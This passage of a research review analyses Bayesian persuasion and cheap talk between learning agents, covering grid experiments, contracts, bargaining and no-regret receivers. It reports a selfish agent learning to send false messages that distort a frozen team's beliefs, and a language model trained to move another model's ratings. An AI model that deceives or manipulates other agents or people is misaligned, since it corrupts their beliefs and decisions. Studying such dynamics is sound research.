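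The sender sees the whole grid. A receiver with poor sight sees only the squares within one step of it, at most nine. One with good sight sees everything within five steps, between 36 and 100 squares depending on where it stands. At each step the receiver decides whether to follow the recommendation. If it doesn't, it heads for the nearest apple it can see, or moves at random if it sees none. The table gives average payoffs per episode over 10 trials, each with 2,000 training episodes and 100 test episodes.

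| Angle | Poor sight: receiver | Sender | Sum | Good sight: receiver | Sender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 107.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 107.3 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 50.3 | 95.6 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 46.6 | 32.2 | 78.8 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 60.4 | 43.3 | 18.2 | 61.5 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 35.3 | −3.4 | 31.9 |
| 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | −41.6 | 31.8 | −74.8 | −43.0 |

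When the receiver has poor sight, the sender's payoff stays near 50 as the angle rises to 90°, while the receiver's falls from 53.7 to −6.3. These senders mostly settled on $p=0$, which the formula explains. A receiver with poor sight earns −20.8 alone, so almost any advice improves its payoff. A receiver with good sight earns 11.7 alone, and its senders were generally more honest, at least until the angle reached 90°.

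The sum falls steeply as the conflict grows, but much of that fall is unrelated to persuasion. An apple is worth $1+\cos\theta$ to the pair, which is 2 at 0° and 1.5 at 60°, so even perfectly honest advice would produce a smaller sum at 60°. Sreenivas and Larson report what the receiver earns alone but not what the sender earns in that case, so the sum can't be compared with what the pair would earn if the sender stayed silent. It can be compared with the sum under honest advice only at 0°, where the sender has no reason to mislead.

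Both baselines can be estimated from the numbers of apples and diamonds collected. Each agent's payoff is about 21 lower than those numbers imply. An unstated rule would explain the gap if an episode lasts 500 steps and each agent loses 0.05 at every step when the receiver collects nothing. It would also explain why opposed senders at 180° sent the receiver to collect 68 diamonds per episode, although neither agent gets any reward for them. Under that rule, a receiver with poor sight finds about 4 apples alone and one with good sight finds about 35. The honesty baseline can be estimated by taking what the receiver collected at 0°, about 75 apples and 4 diamonds, and calculating the payoff for it at the other angles.

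| Angle | Poor sight: alone (estimate) | With the sender | Good sight: alone (estimate) | With the sender | Honest advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −42 | 107 | 23 | 107 | 107 |
| 30° | −41 | 96 | 20 | 92 | 99 |
| 45° | −41 | 83 | 15 | 79 | 88 |
| 60° | −42 | 60 | 8 | 61 | 73 |
| 90° | −44 | 41 | −9 | 32 | 37 |
| 180° | −49 | −42 | −46 | −43 | −42 |

The silence estimates assume that a receiver on its own runs into two diamonds per episode. Assuming any other number from zero to four would change the estimates by at most about 2.

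Total payoff was higher with a self-interested sender than with a silent one at every angle, usually by a lot. Between 30° and 60° it was lower than with an honest sender, by as much as 12 or 13 points at 60°. At 90°, when the receiver had poor sight, total payoff was slightly higher with the self-interested sender than with the honest one. At that angle an apple and a diamond are worth the same to the pair, so only the number of objects matters. The receiver followed directions to diamonds and picked up apples it happened to pass, collecting 83 objects, compared with 79 under honest advice.

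### Why an opponent's advice helped

At 180° the sender's and receiver's interests are opposed, except that both are penalised for empty steps, so the sender should reveal almost nothing. Yet the receiver scored higher with the sender than alone, by 15 points with poor sight and 20 with good sight. By the same estimates as before, the sender did worse than it would have by staying silent. It scored −35 instead of about −29 when the receiver had poor sight, and −75 instead of about −58 when the receiver had good sight. It could not stay silent because the model makes it recommend a move at every step.

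This is probably because the receiver wanders at random when it can't see an apple. Any directions are better than that, because they take it across the grid and past squares it hasn't looked at. Sreenivas and Larson reran the experiment with a receiver that searches the grid systematically when alone, and it earned −11.1 with poor sight and 22.3 with good sight. Against a fully opposed sender, its gain from the advice shrank to less than 2 points in both conditions. So most of the benefit from an opponent's advice in the main runs came from the receiver's poor searching when it had no advice. At 90° the better searcher still gained 13 to 15 points, which is more convincing evidence that selfish advice can be worth having.

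### What better sight does to the sum

Up to 60°, the receiver's better sight mostly moved payoff from one agent to the other. At 60°, the receiver gained 32 and the sender lost 31. Lin and colleagues also found that their sender earned less when the receiver could see more.

At 90°, better sight helped the receiver but lowered the total payoff from 41.4 to 31.9, because the receiver followed fewer directions and collected 74 objects instead of 83. In the rerun, the total was higher with good sight (34.3) than with poor sight (27.3). This reversal could be due to chance, since the sender's payoff varied widely between the poor-sight runs, but the original result doesn't hold for every kind of receiver.

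Theory gives no general reason to expect the effect to be positive or negative. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives the example of a regulator who wants a depositor to keep money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gains 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, and one who runs gets 0. If the depositor has no other information, the regulator can persuade it to stay whenever the bank is solvent and in 90 percent of the cases where it is insolvent. Now suppose the depositor and the regulator both see a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The depositor's own information tightens the obedience constraints, so the regulator can persuade it to stay in only 57 percent of the insolvent cases.

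The depositor's payoff rises from 0 to 0.165, exactly what it would earn by relying on its own signal. If the regulator gets 1 each time the depositor stays, the regulator's payoff falls by the same 0.165 and the sum is unchanged. If the regulator gets 2, the depositor's better information lowers the sum, and if it gets one half, the sum rises. As in the letter example, whether the sum rises or falls depends on whether the sender's gain from a bad decision, $g$, exceeds the receiver's loss, $L$.

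Better information can hurt the receiver if the sender can't see it. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, proved that more precise public information never hurts the receiver or helps the sender, under assumptions that fit the letter game. With private information and only two states, there are always cases where more precise information hurts the receiver and helps the sender.

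Suppose, for example, that a recruiter's own interview leaves it either hopeful, believing that the student is 40 percent likely to be strong, or doubtful, at 25 percent. The professor doesn't know which. His best scheme recommends every strong student and a third of the weak ones, which is just selective enough to convince a doubtful recruiter. A hopeful recruiter would have accepted a less selective scheme, so it makes a profit. On average, the professor earns 0.56 and the recruiter 0.11.

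Now suppose the interviews improve, so that a doubtful recruiter is only 10 percent confident that a student is strong, while a hopeful one is still 40 percent confident but occurs more often. To convince a doubtful recruiter, the professor would have to recommend very few weak students. He does better by convincing only the hopeful recruiter, which he can do while recommending up to two thirds of the weak students. His payoff is then 0.62 and the recruiter's is zero. The total falls from 0.67 to 0.62 because the doubtful recruiter now turns away some strong students.

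### Selling honest advice

In Sreenivas and Larson's contracts, the sender offers a level of honesty $p$ in exchange for a share $c$ of the receiver's reward. If the receiver accepts, the sender collects its own reward plus $c$ times the receiver's, so it also shares any losses. If the receiver refuses, it acts alone for that episode.

A sender that owns part of the receiver's payoff has a stake in its success. Selfish advice still earns the sender something directly, but now it also reduces the value of the share. Full honesty becomes the better choice once $c$ exceeds

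$$\hat c=\frac{\text{what the sender gains from selfish advice}}{\text{what the receiver loses from it}}.$$

This threshold is below 1 only if the receiver loses more than the sender gains, so that honest advice gives a higher total payoff than fully selfish advice. Contracts should therefore make the sender honest in exactly those cases where persuasion would lower the total payoff compared with honesty.

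In the letter game, $\hat c=g/L$. With the original payoffs it is 1, so no share short of the recruiter's whole payoff makes the professor prefer honesty. The experimental results are consistent with this. With contracts, the professor earned 0.55 and the recruiter 0.02, almost the same as before, because persuasion had already left the recruiter almost nothing to hand over. If the recruiter instead loses 2 from a weak hire, the professor's best scheme without payments gives him 1/2 and the recruiter 0. If he takes 60 percent of the recruiter's payoff, honest letters earn him 0.53 and leave the recruiter 0.13, and the sum rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He would prefer a larger share, and at a share close to 1 he would keep nearly the whole 2/3.

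The share of the reward that a sender can ask for depends on what the receiver earns alone. On the grid, honest advice is worth 53.7 to the receiver. A receiver with good sight earns 11.7 alone, so it should refuse to give up more than 78 percent. A receiver with poor sight loses 20.8 alone, so it should accept any share, since even giving up everything leaves it with 0. The paper's derivation sets the receiver's payoff alone to zero, so it doesn't show this difference, but the difference fits the contracts that the senders learned to offer. They could ask for shares in steps of 20 percent. When interests were reasonably close, they promised honest advice for 60 percent of the reward from a receiver with good sight, and took 80 percent or more from one with poor sight.

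The form of payment also affects what the sender maximizes. Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, attach a price to each recommendation, which the receiver pays only if it obeys. With two actions and unrestricted prices, the sender maximizes its own payoff plus twice the receiver's, rather than the sum of the two payoffs. This is because a better recommendation makes obeying more attractive and disobeying less so, and the sender can charge for both.

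In the original letter game, hiring a weak student scores $1-2=-1$ by this measure, so the professor writes honest letters. He can then charge 1 per strong student for the advice to hire and 1 per weak student for the advice not to, since the recruiter would lose that much by doing the opposite. The professor gets 4/3 and the recruiter gets −2/3, which is far worse for the recruiter than silence. Dughmi and colleagues note that such charges make sense only if the sender controls access to the actions. Otherwise the recruiter would decline to take part and hire nobody, and Sreenivas and Larson's receiver keeps that option.

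### Why contracts lowered the sum

On the grid, contracts usually raised the sender's payoff, but they lowered the receiver's in eleven of the twelve conditions and their combined payoff in all twelve. The figures in brackets are the combined payoffs without contracts.

| Angle | Poor sight: receiver | Sender | Sum | Good sight: receiver | Sender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.3 | 78.5 | 84.8 (107.4) | 20.1 | 81.0 | 101.1 (107.3) |
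| 30° | 3.4 | 83.1 | 86.5 (95.6) | 17.5 | 70.5 | 88.0 (91.7) |
| 45° | 5.5 | 69.3 | 74.8 (82.8) | 20.8 | 56.7 | 77.5 (78.8) |
| 60° | 3.8 | 50.5 | 54.2 (60.4) | 23.6 | 34.0 | 57.6 (61.5) |
| 90° | −3.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 (41.4) | 20.2 | 6.5 | 26.6 (31.9) |
| 180° | −8.4 | −33.9 | −42.3 (−41.6) | 11.3 | −55.0 | −43.8 (−43.0) |

Several of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce twelve gaps in the same direction, and the rerun with the better searcher gave a lower sum in eleven of twelve conditions. The theory predicts the opposite. At 60°, replacing an apple with a diamond lowers the receiver's payoff by 1 and raises the sender's by about 0.37, so a 40 percent share should be enough to produce full honesty and raise the sum to about 73. With poor sight, contracts instead lowered the sum from 60 to 54.

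The payments can't explain the loss, because they cancel in the sum, so the receiver must have collected less. At 0°, dishonesty can't explain it either, since every value of $p$ gives the same advice. That leaves refusals and poor use of the advice. If refusals explained all of the loss at 0°, the receiver with poor sight would have turned down about 15 percent of offers, and the one with good sight about 7 percent. The same arithmetic implies average shares of 79 and 61 percent, close to the offers that Sreenivas and Larson describe, so refusals probably account for most of the loss at 0°.

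A receiver should not have refused those offers, but it had to learn that by trial and error. Contracts increased the sender's options from 6 values of $p$ to 36 offers, so each offer got an average of 56 trials in 2,000 episodes. The receiver had to learn whether to accept each offer while still learning how to use the advice. High prices also weaken the reward signal the receiver learns from. If it gives up its entire reward, it earns 0 whatever it does, so it cannot learn from that reward to follow directions well.

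At 90° with poor sight, contracts lowered the sender's own score by 13 points, even though it could still have given its old advice for free. A sender that had learned the game properly would not have done worse with an extra option.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, had already found this gap between theory and training in games without hidden information. Their contracts move reward between agents according to what each one does. In one example, two agents lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. If a contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The paper proves that when one agent can propose any such contract and the others can refuse it, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes the sum of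 payoffs.

In simple games, standard deep reinforcement learning came close to this. In Cleanup with four or eight agents it fell well short, and Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the agents were proposing contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. They therefore trained the agents on randomly drawn contracts for the first nine tenths of training, and only then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. This raised total payoff in the harder games. Sreenivas and Larson's agents learned everything at once, so training them in two stages might recover much of the payoff lost under their contracts.

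It probably wouldn't help the receiver much. In the theorem by Christoffersen and colleagues, the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain, and the others get only what they would have had by refusing. But at 0° with poor sight, the better searcher in Sreenivas and Larson's rerun kept 24.9 under contracts, compared with 6.3 for the original receiver, even though it would still have got −11.1 by acting alone. They attribute this to a greater tendency to turn down exploitative offers.

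## Receivers that do not adapt or learn in predictable ways

A receiver that can ignore bad advice can always get at least its silence payoff, but one that has stopped learning may not. If a designer freezes the recruiter's network once it has learned to hire on letter A, the network will keep hiring on letter A whatever the professor does next. The guarantee that persuasion never lowers total payoff below the silence baseline assumes that the receiver knows how the sender currently behaves, so it may not hold for a frozen receiver, which learned only from the sender's earlier behaviour.

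If the professor earns 1 per hire and now writes letter A for everyone, the total payoff is lower than if the professor wrote no letters once the recruiter loses more than 2 on each weak hire. This couldn't happen to the receiver that Calvano and colleagues studied, because it always knew the sender's current scheme.

### A team that could not stop listening

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) is the clearest early study of receivers that do not adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team of agents to maximize the team's total reward while sharing messages over a common channel. They then froze the team, replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained that agent for at least twice as long as they had trained the team. Unlike the professor, this selfish agent has several receivers,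 and it also moves around and collects rewards itself.

There were three tasks, all on grids:

- In coverage, six agents explore a 24×24 grid with obstacles on 40 percent of its squares. An agent earns 1 for entering a square that nobody has visited yet.
- Split coverage is similar, but the agents start in the left half of the grid and only squares in the right half earn a reward. A single gap connects the two halves.
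- In path planning, 16 agents in a small warehouse each have to reach their own goal. An agent earns 1 for every step it spends there, out of 50. Two agents can't occupy the same square, and none of them can see where the others are.

Blumenkamp and Prorok report average rewards per agent. The totals below are the team's average multiplied by its five or fifteen remaining members, plus the selfish agent's reward.

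| Task | Condition | Selfish agent | Each team member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish agent silent | 45.5 | 58.6 | 338.5 |
| | Selfish agent sends messages | 103.7 | 45.6 | 331.7 |
| | Team retrained | 32.9 | 60.8 | 336.9 |
| Split coverage | Selfish agent silent | 27.6 | 47.5 | 265.1 |
| | Selfish agent sends messages | 90.9 | 34.8 | 264.9 |
| | Team retrained | 10.4 | 50.8 | 264.4 |
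| Path planning | Selfish agent silent | 17.8 | 28.0 | 437.8 |
| | Selfish agent sends messages | 37.7 | 8.9 | 171.2 |
| | Team retrained | 5.6 | 27.1 | 412.1 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in every task. In the two coverage tasks, it gained almost exactly what the others lost, so the total barely changed. In path planning, the total fell by 61 percent. The selfish agent gained about 20 points while the fifteen others lost about 19 points each, so together they lost more than 14 points for each point it gained.

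The coverage totals would have looked much the same whatever messages the agents sent each other. Each square gives a reward only once, the first grid has about 346 free squares, and the test episodes were long enough for the agents to reach nearly all of them. The total therefore shows whether the agents covered the grid but not how quickly, even though the aim was to cover it quickly. Path planning has no such fixed pool of rewards, so an agent stuck in a corridor gets no reward and no other agent collects the one it missed.

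These comparisons are with a selfish agent that stays silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not test a selfish agent that reported honestly.

### How the selfish agent learned to mislead

The messages are lists of numbers that feed directly into the other agents' networks. The selfish agent's training rule was

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n(s)\Big],$$

where $\theta^n$ are its own parameters, $z$ is what all the agents observe, $A^n$ is its own advantage and the sum runs over every agent $j$, including itself. If a teammate's move turned out well for the selfish agent, the rule adjusted its messages to make that move more likely.

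This resembles the extra term in Lin and colleagues' signalling gradient, but here it doesn't count anything twice. The observation fully determines the message, so there is no separate term for the choice of message. The agent also needs access to its teammates' networks during training, which an outsider joining a real team might not have.

To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder network on 50,000 examples from cooperative agents to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. In the coverage tasks it recovered a map of the squares the agent had visited, and in path planning it recovered the agent's goal. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, the maps and goals it produced were wrong.

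The frozen teammates could read only the old code, so they were affected by what a message meant in that code, even if decoding failed only because the selfish agent used a different one. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder to read each receiver's network at the point where it had combined the incoming messages. This decoder reconstructed each agent's estimate of which squares the whole team had covered, and in their examples the selfish agent's messages distorted that estimate. This comes closer to observing a false belief than most work on learned signals does.

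The selfish agent received no reward for lying or for harming the team. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adversarial communication emerges when rewards come from a finite pool or when agents compete for resources. They tested this by putting the selfish agent and the team in separate halves of a divided grid, with the channel still open. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half, and its messages made no difference to anyone's reward. Competition seems to explain why the agent misleads its teammates, but it doesn't explain how much total payoff falls, since the agents competed in all three tasks and the total collapsed in only one.

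### Letting the team learn again

When Blumenkamp and Prorok resumed the team's training, its members regained nearly all of what they had lost, or more. The selfish agent ended up earning less than it had by staying silent, with 32.9 instead of 45.5 in coverage and 5.6 instead of 17.8 in path planning.

The team couldn't ignore just one member's messages, because each agent's network adds up its neighbours' messages before using them. It must have learned either to recognize the false messages by their content or to rely less on all messages. The first seems more likely, at least in split coverage, where the retrained agents averaged 50.8 each, compared with 38.9 for a cooperative team with no messages.

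The selfish agent apparently couldn't respond to the retrained team, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. If the agent had kept learning, it might have found new ways to mislead its teammates, or given up and been honest. The experiment shows that a team can learn to resist one fixed set of lies.

### A learner that counts

A sender can exploit even a receiver that never stops learning, if it knows how the receiver learns. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) starts with a receiver that is merely imprecise. It knows the sender's scheme but may take any action whose expected payoff is within some small amount of the best.

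They prove that this makes little difference to the sender, provided each action is the single best one in some state. Suppose the judge who starts out 30 percent sure of guilt gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If it tolerates verdicts up to 0.03 worse than the best, it might convict at a 48.5 percent chance of guilt or insist on slightly over 51.5 percent. The prosecutor's best conviction rate is then between 58 and 62 percent, compared with 60 percent when the judge always picks the best verdict.

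In the proof, the sender follows its usual scheme except that, with a small probability $\alpha$, it recommends whatever is best for the receiver. In the original letter game, with $\alpha=0.1$, the professor recommends 45 percent of weak students instead of half. This lowers the professor's payoff by 0.033 per student and raises the recruiter's by the same amount. It also makes hiring a recommended student clearly better for the recruiter than refusing.

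The same trick lets a sender get close to its committed payoff against a receiver that learns from past rounds, as in the later no-regret result. The sender needs to know only how quickly the receiver's errors shrink, not the exact algorithm it uses.

A sender that varies its scheme can sometimes do much better than that. In Chen and Lin's example, the state is Good or Bad with equal probability, and the receiver guesses which. A correct guess gives the receiver 1 and the sender 0, and a wrong guess does the reverse. Against a fully rational receiver, the sender should reveal nothing, and each side then averages 1/2.

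Their receiver keeps a separate tally for each of two signals. It guesses whichever state has come up more often after that signal, and picks at random when the tally is level. The sender exploits this as follows:

1. It sends signal 2 until a Good state occurs, and sends signal 1 in that round.
2. It goes back to signal 2 until a Bad state occurs, and sends signal 1 in that round.
3. It repeats these two steps forever.

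After signal 1, the states therefore alternate between Good and Bad. Whenever the state is Good, the tally is tied and the receiver guesses at random. Whenever it is Bad, Good is one ahead in the tally, so the receiver wrongly guesses Good. The sender earns $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac34$ per round on signal 1 and about 1/2 on signal 2. Each signal is sent in half of the rounds, so the sender averages 5/8.

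The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the receiver averages 3/8, 1/8 below its silence payoff. The sum stays at 1 only because of the payoff units. If a correct guess were worth 2 to the receiver, both agents would behave as before, but the sum would be 1.375, compared with 1.5 under silence.

### What a good learning rule protects

The counting receiver loses because it never checks whether its method works. After signal 1 it is right only a quarter of the time, but it would be right half the time if it always guessed Good.

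A no-regret receiver earns at least its silence payoff on average, less an amount that shrinks to zero over time, because one of the fixed responses that its regret is measured against is to take the default action whatever the signal. This holds even if the sender keeps changing its scheme and promises nothing. If the sender also plans well enough over the whole sequence to earn at least its own silence payoff, total payoff can't end up below its level under silence. The receiver needs feedback on its own payoffs and the ability to ignore the signals, but it doesn't need correct beliefs about the sender.

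Suppose, for example, that a recruiter keeps hiring on letter A as long as its total gain from doing so is positive. The professor writes honest letters for 300 students, and he and the recruiter each gain 100. He then recommends the next 300 students regardless of quality. He gains another 300, while the recruiter loses the 100 it had gained and stops hiring. A frozen recruiter would have kept hiring and losing. Over all 600 students, the professor averages 2/3 per student and the recruiter 0, the same as under the professor's best scheme, so building up trust first gains him nothing extra.

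Some no-regret receivers still give the sender more than its payoff with commitment. Lin and Chen prove this for learners that mostly respond to each signal with the action that has the highest total payoff for that signal so far, which include several standard algorithms. In their example, the sender uses two signals honestly for the first half of the rounds and then swaps their meanings. The receiver earns about 1/2 per round in the first half and loses about 1/2 per round in the second, because its running totals take so long to reverse. Overall it earns close to zero, its silence payoff.

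A stricter standard, no swap regret, rules this out. A receiver meets this standard if it couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it took that action after a given signal. Against such a receiver, the sender's average payoff can exceed its payoff with commitment only by an amount that shrinks to zero over time, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and changes its scheme every round. With only two actions the two standards are equivalent, so the professor can't average noticeably more than 2/3 against any no-regret recruiter, and Lin and Chen's example needs a third action.

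Small mistakes by the receiver can also cause surprisingly large losses for the sender. In the letter game, a recruiter whose regret averages just 0.0001 per student can lower the professor's payoff by about 0.016. The recruiter only has to ignore about one recommendation in eighty, provided each ignored recommendation was barely worth following. To protect himself, the professor has to be more honest than he would be with a perfect recruiter, which leaves the recruiter a gain of about 0.008 per student.

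### Receivers with a fixed bias

Some receivers respond to the sender's current scheme but always misjudge it in the same way. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, the receiver moves only part of the way from its prior belief to the correct one. Li and Lin's receiver is also biased because it starts from a wrong prior, which they suggest a receiver could end up with after learning from a mistaken model of the world.

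The letter game shows how these errors change payoffs. The table covers the case where the professor gets 1 for each hire, the recruiter loses 4 for each weak hire, and the professor knows the recruiter's bias. Their payoffs sum to 0 if the professor stays silent and to 0.67 if the letters are honest.

| Recruiter | Weak students recommended | Professor | Recruiter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the letters correctly | 12.5% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
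| Moves three quarters of the way to the correct belief | 2.3% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Thinks 45 percent of students are strong | 20.5% | 0.47 | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| Frozen, always hires on a recommendation | 100% | 1 | −2.33 | −1.33 |

The sceptical recruiter does better than the one that judges correctly, because the professor has to be more honest to convince it. But if the sceptical recruiter moved less than 70 percent of the way, even fully honest letters wouldn't persuade it to hire, and both sides would get nothing.

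The optimistic recruiter does worse than it would by ignoring the letters, and it keeps losing for as long as it holds its belief. The professor's gain keeps the total payoff positive in this example, but the total would be negative if a hire were worth less than about 0.45 to him. The recruiter already reasons correctly from a false premise, so better reasoning about the letters wouldn't help. It could find out that the letters were costing it money by comparing its actual profit from hiring with the zero it would get by refusing.

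### Training a language model against a fixed one

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to persuade another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose parameters stayed fixed throughout. The receiver rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the sender's reward was the increase in that rating. The claims came from debate sites and earlier persuasion research.

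Cheng and You base their framework on Bayesian persuasion, but their sender writes its message after seeing the state, and the receiver never sees a signalling scheme. In this report's terms, this is cheap talk with a frozen receiver, and the sender is in much the same position as the selfish agent on the grid.

Training raised the sender's average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a single message there was almost no gain before or after training. The improvement carried over to receivers that the sender had not trained against:

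| Receiver | Untrained sender | Trained sender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Cheng and You tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The trained figures are for one of them, and the other gave similar results. They take the transfer as a sign that the sender did not just learn the weaknesses of one model, which seems reasonable. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained 3-billion-parameter sender moved Mistral by 1.34 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, moved Llama by 1.27.

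Mistral also seems to have given the arguments too much weight. A receiver informed that a sender always argues for the claim should discount the arguments enough that its belief doesn't change on average. Rounding its reported belief to the nearest point on the scale can shift its average rating by at most one point, but a single message from the untrained sender shifted Mistral's by 1.21. The claims might have been better supported than Mistral's initial ratings implied, but a failure to discount one-sided arguments seems the simpler explanation.

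Cheng and You describe their framework as focusing on "truthful, welfare-improving persuasion", but their results tables give only the sender's gains. Their model defines a payoff for the receiver based on how well its stance matches the truth, but many of the claims are matters of opinion, with no agreed answer to score the stance against. With factual claims, they could have measured whether the receiver's answers got better or worse. Retraining the receiver on those results would show how much of the sender's gain depended on the receiver being unable to learn to discount what the sender says.

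## How receivers, rival senders and designers can change the split

If the recruiter follows the professor's letters whenever they are even slightly better than having no letters, the professor gets nearly all the gain. For example, a professor who recommends every strong student and 49 percent of the weak ones earns 0.66 per student, while the recruiter earns 0.007, about 1 percent of their combined payoff.

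### Refusing advice that is worth taking

A recruiter that cares about future students has a reason to turn these letters down. Each refusal lowers its payoff by only 0.007. If the professor responds by becoming fully honest, the recruiter gains 0.327 on every later student, and the gain from one student offsets the loss from 49 refusals. To remedy this, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023 adding slack to the obedience constraint, which increases the recruiter's loss from each refusal.

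The professor bears most of the loss from the dispute, 0.66 per student. But giving in would permanently halve his payoff, so he may prefer to wait for the recruiter to back down, and while they wait the total is zero. In the original letter game, honest letters never make up for that loss, because they produce the same total as his best scheme. If a weak hire lowered the recruiter's payoff by 2 instead of 1, honesty would raise the total by 1/6 per student. Each refusal would lower the total by 1/2, so it would take three honest letters to make up for one refusal.

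Refusal also works only on a sender that can change its scheme. If the professor has committed to one scheme for all his students, the recruiter gains nothing by refusing. The threat to refuse also fails if he can choose a new scheme for each student but both sides know which student is last. The recruiter has no reason to refuse a worthwhile letter about the last student, so the professor will use his best scheme for that student whatever happened before. Refusing the second-to-last letter therefore achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier letter.

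### Planning for a receiver that looks ahead

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, proved that finding the best advice for a far-sighted receiver is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty arises because the receiver can choose where to go next partly for the advice it will get there. Lin and colleagues connected the difficulty with the recruiter's refusals, but it arises even when the sender has committed to a scheme that no refusal can change.

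In one example, the receiver starts in a place where it must guess between two actions, and a correct guess pays both agents 1. It then moves to a second place, where it can either continue to the sender's preferred destination or go back. Rewards halve with each step. If the sender always reveals the right action, a short-sighted receiver continues to the destination and the sender gets 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps going back for more good advice, and the sender gets only 4/3. The sender can break this loop by naming the right action only 55 percent of the time. Going back is then no longer worthwhile for the receiver, and the sender gets about 5.55.

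The best amount of honesty in one place depends on what the receiver can do in the others. Gan and colleagues show that finding the sender's best scheme can be as hard as finding the largest group of points in a network in which no two are connected. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the sender any fixed fraction of its best payoff. For a short-sighted receiver, by contrast, linear programming finds the best scheme efficiently.

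The sender can also threaten to stop giving advice. In the example, it could reveal the right action every time but go silent for ever if the receiver turns back. This gets the sender the full 6. An efficient algorithm can find such a plan in general, though better plans may exist. The receiver is then guaranteed only what it would get without advice, so looking ahead alone does not protect it.

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to avoid the hardness result for problems with a fixed number of steps. The sender promises the receiver an amount of future reward, and this number replaces the history of what has happened. If the sender keeps its promises and the receiver tolerates a small loss from following the advice, the algorithm efficiently finds a plan that gives the sender its best payoff.

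Suppose that half the time the recruiter has to turn down another deal, worth 1/3, to wait for the professor's letter. The professor can promise an honest letter, also worth 1/3 to the recruiter, whenever the recruiter has turned down a deal, and use his own best scheme otherwise. He then averages 1/2. A professor with no memory would treat both cases alike and average 1/3, either by always being honest or by losing the recruiter half the time. With the promise, the recruiter averages 1/6, which is what it would get from the other deals alone. The total payoff is the same as if the professor were always honest, but he gets a larger share.

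### Who makes the first offer

In their 2025 bargaining paper, Lin and colleagues separate two advantages the sender has in Bayesian persuasion: it knows more than the receiver, and it proposes first. The professor announces a scheme, and the recruiter can only accept or reject it. If the recruiter rejects it, both get their silence payoffs, which form the disagreement point. The professor can impose the same outcome by writing identical letters about everyone.

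The recruiter could instead go first, by announcing that it will follow the letters only if its own payoff is at least as high as the professor's. He would then have to be fully honest, and each would get 1/3. Either agent therefore gains 1/3 by proposing first. The recruiter can't get more than 1/3, because that is what it earns when it knows everything.

The recruiter must commit to its announcement as firmly as the professor commits to his. If the professor ignores the recruiter's announcement and binds himself to recommending 49 percent of weak students, the recruiter would do slightly better by hiring a recommended student than by refusing.

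The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on who speaks first. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. If the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $y$ of the weak ones, that product is

$$\frac{1+2y}{3}\cdot\frac{1-2y}{3}=\frac{1-4y^2}{9}.$$

It is largest at $y=0$, so the bargaining solution is for the professor to write honest letters. It is zero at $y=\tfrac12$, the professor's best scheme. The total payoff is 2/3 in both cases, so bargaining here changes how fair the split is but not total welfare.

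With other payoffs, a fair bargain can raise or lower the total. If the professor gets 2 for each hire, the Nash solution is still honesty, because rescaling one agent's payoffs doesn't change the solution. But the total is then 1, compared with 4/3 under his best scheme. If he gets 1 for each hire and the recruiter loses 2 from a weak hire, the solution is again honesty, which raises the total from 1/2 to 2/3.

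Taking turns to propose also makes bargains fairer, but only between patient agents. In Rubinstein's model, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the sum's value by $\delta$. The first proposer gets a share of $1/(1+\delta)$, which is 53 percent when $\delta$ is 0.9 but 91 percent when $\delta$ is 0.1, the discount factor in the 2023 signalling experiments.

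Lin and colleagues tested these ideas by asking language models to play rational, self-interested agents in 87 versions of bargaining and persuasion, running each version 12 times. They used 62 versions with known solutions to screen the models. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between their answers and the known solutions. Three models without extended reasoning had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

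For repeated persuasion, the researchers predicted that the proposer would get 2/3 if the same agent always proposed and 1/3 if the agents took turns. The two models' results correlated with these predictions at 0.94 and 0.93. The table shows the proposer's average earnings when o3 played.

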